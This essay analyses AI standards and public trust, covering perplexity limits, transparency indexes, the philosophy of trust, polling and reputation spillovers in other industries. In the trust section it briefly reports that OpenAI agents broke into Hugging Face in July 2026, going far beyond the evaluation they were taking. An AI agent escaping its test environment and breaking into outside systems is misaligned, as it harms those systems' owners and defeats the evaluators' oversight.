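Pachocki chose this measure mainly because most of what AI can do comes from learning to predict. Progress in prediction should therefore show up before, and across, many particular abilities. Some evidence supports this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders had no comparable view of this trend until OpenAI published its data, which Pachocki acknowledges gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

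Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss a far better measure of capability than the total computing power used in training. But he objected to using loss as a limit for three reasons, which *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes in full.

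Kaplan first objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Lorica gives o3 a score of 149, with roughly the same loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined models that anyone can download. He found that those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the pace of the best open models. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

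Kaplan also worries that developers could cheat by making a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones would require auditors who could read a company's training code and data, and some changes might have legitimate reasons.

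His last objection is that if developers agree to limit only pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so their results can't be compared. Even on the same text, average loss per token would depend on how each model splits the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 200 longer ones, their average losses are 0.80 and 1.00, and the second model looks worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for a change in how text is split into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

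*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident the models are. In a quiz with two possible answers to each question, one model might be right 90 per cent of the time and always give its chosen answer a probability of 99.9 per cent. Another might be right 80 per cent of the time and always give its chosen answer a probability of 80 per cent. The first model is more accurate, but it has the higher perplexity, about 2.0 compared with 1.6, because it is so confident when it is wrong.

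Pachocki's essay, as Larsen and colleagues summarise it, already concedes that companies are hard to compare, that perplexity is far removed from practical tests, that advances also come from outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as a baseline that the industry could improve, and think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all frontier developers. That seems right, and dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the tokenisation problem. The third party would have to keep the dataset secret, because a model trained on the test text would predict it unusually well.

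A shared dataset would give the industry a common measure of pretraining, but it would not solve the problem of reinforcement learning. Developers would also still need to agree on a limit and a referee. Pachocki's essay does not name a referee, but The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. For now, each company's curve is useful mainly for tracking that company's own progress.

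### Transparency: two indexes

Developers usually describe a new model in a document called a model card or system card. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies use these documents unevenly. *Building trust in AI* adds that Anthropic found standard model cards often failed to convey key information to non-specialists, so it began publishing simpler reports alongside them. Two well-known indexes are meant to make the comparison for readers.

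The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes from academic researchers, many of them at Stanford University. It has 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a developer could disclose. They cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it after release. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on transparency. IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Most of the large frontier developers were in the middle. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and what happened after release.

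The fall in the average overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers also revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The 81-point gap between first and last place is harder to dismiss, since all the companies were scored on the same indicators. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models openly, objected to the first edition in 2023. Its paper *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* complained, among other things, that many indicators suited companies selling a product better than groups releasing models for research.

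Adding up indicators also gives every disclosure equal weight, although a patient might care far more about test results than about electricity use. And the index gives a supplier the same credit for publishing a terrible safety result as for publishing an excellent one. This is the right way to measure transparency, but a high score does not show that a supplier is careful.

The AI Safety Index tries to judge more directly how careful AI companies are. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes the index. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from A to F in areas such as risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing.

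In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai) got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people. The top three had improved since the first edition a year earlier, when Anthropic got a C and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D+.

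These grades depend on judgement. The experts have no agreed threshold for a B, and another panel might give existing harms more weight relative to future catastrophes. The institute's campaigning gives companies a reason to dispute a bad grade, although its use of outside graders weakens that objection. The panel also has to rely largely on what companies disclose, so companies can raise their grades partly by writing good documents, as they can with the scores for safety frameworks.

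The indexes weaken the second premise somewhat. xAI was at or near the bottom of both, and a reader can reasonably conclude that it told outsiders less than most of its competitors did. The comparison is much less useful near the top. Anthropic shared the highest grade in the safety index, and a year later Claude had the highest error rate that NPR reported from the voting test. A company can plan carefully for catastrophic risks while its model still gives poor answers about polling places, so readers can learn little about a particular use from one overall grade.

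### What independent testers and expert buyers can see

Someone sceptical of the second premise could reply that most people rely on specialists to assess complicated products, and AI has plenty of specialists. ARC Prize made it possible to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on equal terms, and the UK institute did something similar for cyberattacks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability and publishes the margins of error. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4, so a buyer can see that a rival one or two points behind may be just as capable.

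These testers are good at measuring what a finished model can do, but they see much less of how a company built it, what incidents occurred along the way and how staff use models the company never releases. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy leaves verifying safety largely to developers or to evaluators they hire to test the final product. Some of the most serious risks arise earlier, such as the theft of a model during development. An evaluator under contract may also need the company's permission to get deep access, and has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

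Expert buyers can test a product on their own work. A hospital choosing between two tools for reading scans can run both on old cases with known diagnoses. If one tool misses 20 per cent of tumours and the other 10 per cent, about 200 tumour cases for each tool would usually be enough to show the difference. If the rates are 2 per cent and 1 per cent, the hospital would need about 2,300 for each. (Both figures assume separate sets of cases, the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.) A large hospital group might have that many cases, but a small clinic would not. The supplier may also update the tool a month later, and the results would then apply to a version no longer on sale.

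The second premise is therefore too strong when a well-equipped buyer has a narrow task and mistakes are common enough to measure. It is much closer to the truth for rare failures and dangerous capabilities. For example, a hospital can't learn from testing a scan reader whether the company behind the underlying model would notice someone using that model to plan an attack.

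## What trust is and whether AI faces a trust crisis

A hospital can measure how often an AI tool misses tumours on scans, but it has to trust the supplier about much else, such as whether the company discloses its security failures. Premises 3 and 4 are that one supplier's failure would damage trust in all of them, and that this loss of trust would do serious harm. Both assume that people have some trust in AI suppliers now. Whether they do depends partly on what "trust" means, since most Americans tell pollsters they are uneasy about AI, yet more of them use it each year.

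### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. She imagines a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. The neighbours may have no choice but to keep buying there, though they now do so with suspicion and anxiety. They can rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish to stay in business. Trust also includes an expectation of good will, in this case that the shopkeeper does not want customers to come to harm. On Baier's first definition, to trust people is to accept that they could harm you through ill will or indifference, without expecting them to.

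Trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours supposedly told the time by his regular habits. If he had overslept one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who watches and constrains other people may rely on them but does not trust them.

Taken strictly, this means that nobody can trust a chatbot, because it is at best unclear whether a language model has good will towards anyone. Many philosophers deny that people trust a chair or the weather, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, even though a collapsing chair can hurt you. The debate about AI needs a broader definition, in which trust is willingness to depend on someone or something whose conduct one cannot fully check. This definition covers systems, companies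 and regulators, and it keeps Baier's point that trusting makes people vulnerable. But it blurs the line between believing that a company means well and counting on its fear of lawsuits, so "reliance" is still a useful word.

Baier's distinction is awkward for people who want standards to build trust, because if monitoring replaces trust with reliance, a strict standard with regular inspections could leave people trusting suppliers less. The gluten-free label works roughly like this. The parent of a child with coeliac disease can buy bread from a company she has never heard of, without any opinion of the baker's character, because the FDA sets the limit and samples the food. She still has to depend on the FDA, whose laboratories she cannot inspect. Her trust has moved from many suppliers to one checker, and most advocates of AI standards would probably be content with that.

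Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with a particular thing. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better is untrustworthy even if he means well, because the parents trusted him only to look after the child. They had to leave him some discretion and didn't think to spell out its limits. AI agents raise the same difficulty. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went far beyond the evaluation they were supposed to be taking.

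### What makes someone worth trusting

Trustworthiness is a property of the person or company that others depend on, whether or not anyone trusts them. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman broke it into ability, benevolence and integrity.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers medical questions. The company's *ability* is how well it does that job, and being good at writing software would not make it good at medicine. Its *benevolence* is how much it cares about patients apart from the money they bring in. A benevolent company would not tune the chatbot to keep lonely people talking. Its *integrity* is how well it sticks to principles that patients find acceptable, such as publishing bad test results along with good ones. An accuracy standard can address ability, and a transparency standard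 can make some failures of integrity easier to spot. Benevolence is hard to write into a standard, because a company can comply with every clause out of self-interest.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has a similar list (competence, honesty and reliability) and concludes from it that people should trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill rejects the common goal of more trust, because the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it.

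Trust can become more accurate even as it falls. Imagine a clinic choosing among ten AI suppliers, five careful and five careless, and trusting four of each. After getting good information, it trusts all five careful suppliers and none of the careless ones. A poll would show a loss of trust, since the clinic now trusts five suppliers instead of eight, but the clinic has gone from five mistakes (trusting four careless suppliers and distrusting one careful one) to none.

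O'Neill also argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, that a good audit gives people reasons to trust or to refuse trust, depending on what it finds, so it doesn't automatically raise trust.

O'Neill is also sceptical of opinion polls. In the essay *A Point of View*, O'Neill says the sensible answer to a question such as "Do you trust teachers?" is "some of them, in some respects". A person may trust a teacher to teach a child maths but not to drive the school minibus. The November 2026 question in YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* has this weakness, since respondents must give one rating to the leaders of very different companies. Polls can still show whether the general mood is changing, but not whether people place their trust well.

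### The system, its maker and its overseer

A patient whose hospital uses AI software to read scans depends on the software to spot a tumour, on the company that makes it to admit and fix faults, and on the hospital and the regulator to notice if the company doesn't. She can trust any one of these without trusting the others.

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 American adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 per cent were comfortable. Yet people were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative work if a human reviewed it, so many apparently trust the clinician more than the software. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. Accuracy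 may not be their only concern about claims, because an insurer saves money when its software rejects one, which gives patients grounds to doubt the insurer's benevolence.

Trust in those who develop and regulate AI is also low. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Of those surveyed, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 per cent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively.

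People who lose trust in an AI system or its maker can switch to another. But if they lose trust in the overseer, its certificates no longer reassure them about any system or maker. The 67 per cent figure therefore casts doubt on the hope that an official standard will restore confidence. However, it is the kind of generic figure O'Neill criticises, and someone who doubts "the government" may still believe an FDA label.

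### When a loss of trust is a crisis

A trust crisis, as the argument for early standards needs the term, has four conditions:

- **Speed:** trust falls within months, from a level that was higher before.
- **Breadth:** it falls across the sector.
- **Behaviour:** people act differently, for example by giving up products or pressing politicians for bans.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** careful suppliers lose trust along with careless ones.

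Suppose 100 hospitals use AI scan readers from five suppliers, 20 per supplier, and one supplier hides a fault that kills patients. If its 20 customers move to a competitor, the other suppliers keep their customers' trust and there is no crisis. It would be a crisis if 60 of the 100 hospitals switched off their scan readers within three months, because at least 40 of them would have abandoned a product from a supplier that did nothing wrong.

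Some people distrust AI and use it anyway. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 35 per cent of people with an unfavourable view of AI still reported using it. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 57 per cent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. These people resemble the customers of Baier's shop, although many have easier reasons to keep using AI, such as low stakes, answers they can check in a minute, or a boss who expects it. We therefore cannot infer trust from use alone, or a crisis from a negative poll.

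Other people trust AI too much. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among employees who used AI at work, 66 per cent had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent had made mistakes because of AI. KPMG helped fund the study and sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in showing that companies need help. Still, these employees were reporting their own carelessness, which people are more likely to understate than exaggerate.

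If a scandal made those employees start checking, their trust would fall and their work would improve. If it made them stop using good and bad products alike, all four conditions could hold and the result might still be better than before. So a trust crisis is not harmful by definition, and premise 4 needs separate evidence.

Deserved distrust is harder to classify. Baier notes that destroying trust can be morally right, since conspiracies also thrive on it. If every AI supplier were careless, a loss of trust in all of them would be accurate, and the condition of indiscriminate effect would not be met. Whether there is a crisis therefore depends on facts about companies that outsiders often cannot see. Outsiders can instead watch whether trust responds to evidence, for instance whether a supplier with good independent test results keeps more of its customers than one without. The classification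 matters because a careful supplier that people wrongly distrust needs a way to prove itself, while a careless one needs to improve its product.

### Whether trust has fallen quickly

Americans' general opinion of AI is clearly negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all based on random samples. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for because their results can be unreliable. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, it found 3 per cent.

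Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) also covers one of the five, conducted by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of a separate poll on the pace of development by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago.

| Survey in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Answers | Source |
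|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 | AI's impact on society over 20 years | 40% negative, 16% positive, 31% equally both | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or good | 55% harm, 34% good | Roser |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited | Roser |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too quick, 8% too slow | Labow |
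| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good | Political Wire |

None of these questions is about trust. A person can think that a chatbot is accurate and its maker honest, and still fear for her job. The answer options also affect the size of the gap, because many people choose a middle answer when the pollster offers one, as 37 per cent did in Pew's June survey.

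A trust crisis requires a fall in trust, for which the evidence is weaker. Roser calculates that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026. But most of the change came early. In Pew's surveys, the share more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026. This rapid rise followed the launch of ChatGPT, not a disaster at an AI company. Many people were probably forming a first opinion of the technology rather than losing trust they already had.

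Gottfried and colleagues provide the most direct figures on trust in AI companies. They found that 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in these companies in both 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, however, lack of confidence fell from 60 to 53 per cent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats. National politics is a likelier cause of these changes than the companies' conduct, which would be expected to move both parties in the same direction.

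Those figures predate the Hugging Face break-in. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults on 12–18 October 2026, and *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that opinion had worsened. More people worried that AI was moving too fast, and many more expected it to harm the environment and school education. Young adults drove the increase on those last two subjects. The margin of error is 1.5 percentage points (Park, 2026, *Methodology*), so chance could explain a change of up to about two points between two surveys of this size. After refusals and dropouts, only 3 per cent of the people Pew originally approached took part. Weighting only partly corrects for this, but the remaining bias should affect a trend less than it affects any single figure.

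The decline is real, but standards for accuracy, safety and transparency would do little to address the main concerns behind it. A chatbot could pass every accuracy test and still use a lot of electricity, and pupils could still use it to write their essays.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, found opinion moving in the other direction. In September 2026, 42 per cent of its respondents viewed AI favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably. By 1–5 October the figures were 46 and 45. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would produce a swing this large roughly one time in fifty, so some of it is probably real. Navigator's result need not contradict Pew's, since Pew measured change over a longer period and asked about particular effects of AI.

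These opinions are unstable. Among Republicans, for example, net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. President Trump had held a summit with technology companies a few weeks before the October poll, which may have improved opinions. In The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Baier describes trust as "easily wounded and not at all easily healed", so an opinion that recovers in a month is probably closer to a mood than to trust in Baier's sense.

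Trust in AI companies therefore does not meet the condition of speed, at least up to February 2026. General opinion worsened later that year, but no survey here shows a collapse.

### How far the distrust extends

Concern about AI is widespread in the United States. In Pew's June survey, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about it. Younger adults use AI the most, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 per cent of those under 30 expected it to be bad for society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent said neither, the most common answer.

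Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes similar wariness on both sides of the Atlantic, and even less trust in technology executives than in the technology. Attitudes vary elsewhere. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 46 per cent of people across the 47 countries were willing to trust AI, including about three in five in emerging economies and two in five in advanced ones. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT, trust had fallen as use of AI rose. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, found that about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans.

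Breadth is therefore the condition that comes closest to being met, especially in rich Western countries. Low trust is widespread there, but the condition requires a widespread fall in trust. The differences between countries also weigh against the simple explanation that AI's failures cause distrust, since Americans and South Koreans can use many of the same models.

### What people do

Surveys show no sign that Americans are abandoning AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although Pew changed the wording of the question between the surveys. About a quarter used them every day. Use of ChatGPT alone rose from 34 to 44 per cent in a year. Haner reports that the share of Americans who get news from chatbots has also grown since 2025, even though these users notice errors.

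According to Navigator, weekly use of AI rose by seven percentage points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 56 per cent, but the share of people who never use it stayed at around 22 per cent. The growth must have come mostly from people who already used AI occasionally. Distrust may be keeping non-users away, which would hold back growth without causing a visible decline, but lack of interest would produce the same figures.

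Growing use of AI could also hide weak loyalty. People who rely on a product without trusting its maker might leave quickly once they had an alternative. But they already expect mistakes, so one more might not shock them. Surveys taken outside a crisis cannot show which effect is stronger.

Distrust of AI may show up in politics before it shows up in the use of AI products. About two-thirds of Americans in the Ipsos poll opposed building new data centres in the country, and even more opposed having them in their own communities. Opposing something in a poll takes little effort, but residents who act on their opposition can block data centres, which the whole industry needs. People are clearly not giving up AI products, so in that respect the behavioural condition for a trust crisis is not met.

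### Whether people can tell the suppliers apart

People can lose trust in AI suppliers indiscriminately only if they fail to distinguish between them, and most Americans seem to know too little to tell them apart. In Navigator's October poll, 65 per cent were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and 83 per cent with Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei.

People who had an opinion of AI leaders rated them similarly. Altman's ratings were 13 per cent favourable and 22 per cent unfavourable, so about 37 per cent of people with a view of him liked him. The equivalent figures were 33 per cent for Amodei, 39 per cent for Elon Musk and 34 per cent for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Yet the expert panel behind the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, and Musk's xAI and Meta a D or D−. The comparison is rough, because people judge Musk and Zuckerberg on far more than AI, and a poll of 1,000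 would include only about 180 people with an opinion of Amodei. But it shows no sign that the public rewards the companies that experts consider more careful.

The same public distinguishes finely between uses of AI, as the healthcare survey showed with translation and insurance claims. Patients know what a wrongly rejected claim would cost them, but they know much less about how OpenAI and Anthropic differ. After a serious failure at one company, they would have little basis for deciding whether to keep relying on the other.

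## How one company's failure can damage trust in all

The argument's third premise is that when one AI supplier fails, people also lose trust in the others. Researchers call it a spillover when one company's failure harms the reputation or sales of companies that did nothing wrong. Some failures in other industries have caused large spillovers, while others have left competitors unharmed or even brought them customers. The outcome depends largely on whether customers think competitors share the fault, and whether those competitors can show that they don't.

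### A market where buyers cannot see quality

Careless sellers can hurt careful ones even without a scandal. The economist George Akerlof explained how in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using used cars as an example. Owners know whether their cars are lemons (American slang for bad cars) and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, so they keep their cars. The cars left on the market are then worse on average, and buyers offer even less.

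The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose hospitals value a careful company's system at $100,000 and a careless company's at $40,000. The careful system costs $80,000 to make and the careless one $30,000. Half of the companies are careful, but hospitals can't tell which half, so they offer the average value, $70,000.

| | Careful maker | Careless maker |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the hospital | 100 | 40 |
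| Cost of making the system | 80 | 30 |
| Profit when every system sells for 70 | −10 | 40 |
| Profit after careful makers leave and the price falls to 40 | No sales | 10 |
| Profit when careful makers carry a reliable label that costs 10 | 10 | 10, without the label |

At a price of 70, careful makers lose 10 on every sale and leave the market. Hospitals notice that only careless systems are left and lower their offer to 40. They would have paid up to 100 for a careful system that costs 80 to make, so each lost sale wastes 20 of value. A reliable label brings those sales back, because a labelled system costs 90 in total, which is still less than hospitals will pay. The label's cost of 10 uses up half of the recovered value, but both sides are still better off than without it.

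The label has to be reliable. If half of the careless makers could also get it, a labelled system would be worth only 80 on average, and careful makers would again lose 10 on each sale. With these numbers, the label works only if at most one in five careless makers can get it.

A scandal at one company can make a healthy market unprofitable for every careful maker. In this example, careful makers can stay in business without a label as long as hospitals believe that at least two-thirds of makers are careful. Suppose hospitals put the share at 75 per cent and pay 85, which leaves careful makers a profit of 5 per sale. One company then fails badly, and hospitals lower their estimate to 60 per cent. They now pay 76, and every careful maker loses 4 per sale even though its product is as good as before.

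The result is more extreme in Akerlof's own model, where nobody trades even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and each is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so no buyer will pay *p*.

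Real markets have defences against this. Akerlof lists guarantees, licences and brand names, which let unhappy customers retaliate by not buying again. AI companies have well-known brands and want repeat business, so they are under more pressure to maintain quality than someone selling one old car. MIT lecture notes describe a "full disclosure principle" as a rough inverse of the lemons principle. If sellers can cheaply prove their quality, the best one will do so, then the next best, until buyers assume that any seller who stays silent has something to hide.

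The lemons model fits AI security and rare dangers much better than it fits accuracy on a narrow task, which a well-equipped buyer can test. Without a shared measure, a careful developer has no easy way to prove that it guards its model well against theft.

### How a reputation attaches to a group

In the lemons model, buyers know the average quality of the market but nothing about individual sellers, whereas real buyers usually know a little about each seller. The economist Jean Tirole (1993) modelled this case in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*. In his model, when buyers have incomplete information about a seller's past behaviour, they also consider the past behaviour of its group.

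A group reputation can work only when buyers see some, but not all, of what each company has done. If they saw everything, they would have no reason to look at a company's competitors to judge it, and no company would gain from protecting the group's reputation if they saw nothing.

Tirole's model has buyers who can give a supplier either a valuable task or a safer, less valuable one. A hospital, for example, might use an AI company's software for diagnosis or only for typing up notes. Some suppliers are always honest and some always cheat. The rest are opportunists, who cheat when the immediate gain is worth more than the damage to their reputation. The model then shows how a single bad period can last:

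1. Cheating briefly becomes more profitable, and the opportunists cheat.
2. Their records are now stained. They have less reputation left to lose, so they keep cheating after the temptation has passed.
3. New suppliers arrive with clean records, but buyers can't be sure that they are new or clean, so they offer them only the less valuable task.
4. Honesty now earns the newcomers very little, and the opportunists among them cheat too, which confirms the buyers' suspicion.

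Buyers can therefore go on distrusting a group long after the original culprits have left it. In this model a short crackdown doesn't help much, because it takes several honest periods in a row to change what buyers expect. Tirole calls this an example, not a general result. The model also requires a large population with steady turnover, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers whom journalists watch closely. It is probably a better fit for the thousands of smaller companies that sell AI products. A careful start-up that can get only note-typing contracts has little reason to pay for the safety work that diagnosis would need.

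### How far suspicion should spread

Some suspicion of competitors is reasonable, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose 100 industries look the same from outside. In 20 of them, all the companies share a faulty practice, such as testing AI agents in environments they can escape. In the other 80, the practice is sound. In a given year, a serious incident has a 50 per cent chance of happening in each faulty industry and a 5 per cent chance in each sound one.

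We would expect incidents in 10 of the faulty industries and 4 of the sound ones. Someone who hears about an incident must be looking at one of these 14 industries, 10 of which are faulty. One incident at one company therefore raises the chance that the industry shares the faulty practice from 20 per cent to 71 per cent.

Suppose a competitor takes an independent check that passes 90 per cent of sound companies and 20 per cent of faulty ones. Of 1,000 companies under this much suspicion, about 714 would be faulty and 286 sound. About 143 of the faulty companies and 257 of the sound ones would pass, so about 36 per cent of the 400 that pass would be faulty.

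Passing one check halves the suspicion but leaves it well above the original 20 per cent. Passing a second, independent check would bring it down to 11 per cent. A lenient check would barely help. If 60 per cent of faulty companies could pass it, a company that passed would still have a 62.5 per cent chance of being faulty.

The result depends most on what people think caused the incident. If the cause was peculiar to one company, such as a stolen password, the incident is about as likely in a sound industry as in a faulty one, and the 20 per cent shouldn't change. But people often don't know the cause, especially with a new technology. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes the psychologists Slovic and Weber, who argue that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand how trains fail. They add that a small accident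 in a poorly understood system can have enormous consequences if people read it as a sign of worse to come. AI is much closer to the second case.

### What happened in other industries

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, studied the effect on other German carmakers. They compared the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group (a difference-in-differences design), and combined this with a model of what car buyers want. Buyers valued the other German companies' cars at $2,057 less on average because of the scandal, and those companies' annual sales fell by 34.6 per cent.

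An earlier version of *Firms and Collective Reputation* estimated that the Volkswagen scandal reduced United States sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Damage to reputation accounted for most of the loss, and a general move away from diesel added to it. Some people who would have bought a Volkswagen chose another German car instead, which offset part of the damage. The exact size of the loss depends on an estimate of what these companies would have sold without the scandal.

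Toys are a closer match to the example of a shared faulty practice. American authorities issued a wave of toy recalls in 2007, mostly because of lead, and almost all of the toys came from China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) examined monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 through 2007. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing sold about 25 per cent less at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. A general fall in spending probably does not explain this, since book sales were flat from 2006 to 2007 and video game sales rose by about 43 per cent. But toys go in and out of fashion quickly, and the researchers admit that no baseline is clearly right.

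Many manufacturers with no recalls also produced in China, so parents had some reason to worry about their toys. In a poll that October, 45 per cent of American adults said they would avoid toys from China. But companies that had recalled one type of toy did not lose extra sales on their other types, and sold more of those than companies with no recalls did. Freedman and colleagues suggest that parents may not have known which company made which toy, or that large companies spent money to shift demand to their unaffected products. Either way, some of the companies behind the recalls avoided part of the damage, while companies without recalls lost sales.

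Barnett and King studied the American chemical industry over a longer period. In December 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The researchers measured how the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations moved in the five days after each of 92 other accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000. The company responsible lost about 1 per cent of its value on average. The harm to other companies grew after Bhopal and shrank after 1989, when the industry introduced a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care.

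Share prices are an indirect measure of trust. Investors may sell because they expect customers to leave, or because they expect new rules or higher insurance premiums across the industry. Barnett and King quote a broker who said that after Bhopal, insurers became reluctant to cover even chemical operations that posed no danger to the public. The fall in spillovers after 1989 could also have other causes, such as fading memories of Bhopal.

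Earlier research summarised by Barnett and King found several industries in which one company's failure hurt the others. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 competitors fell by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, electricity companies in general lost value. The first chairman of the nuclear industry's own safety institute concluded that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

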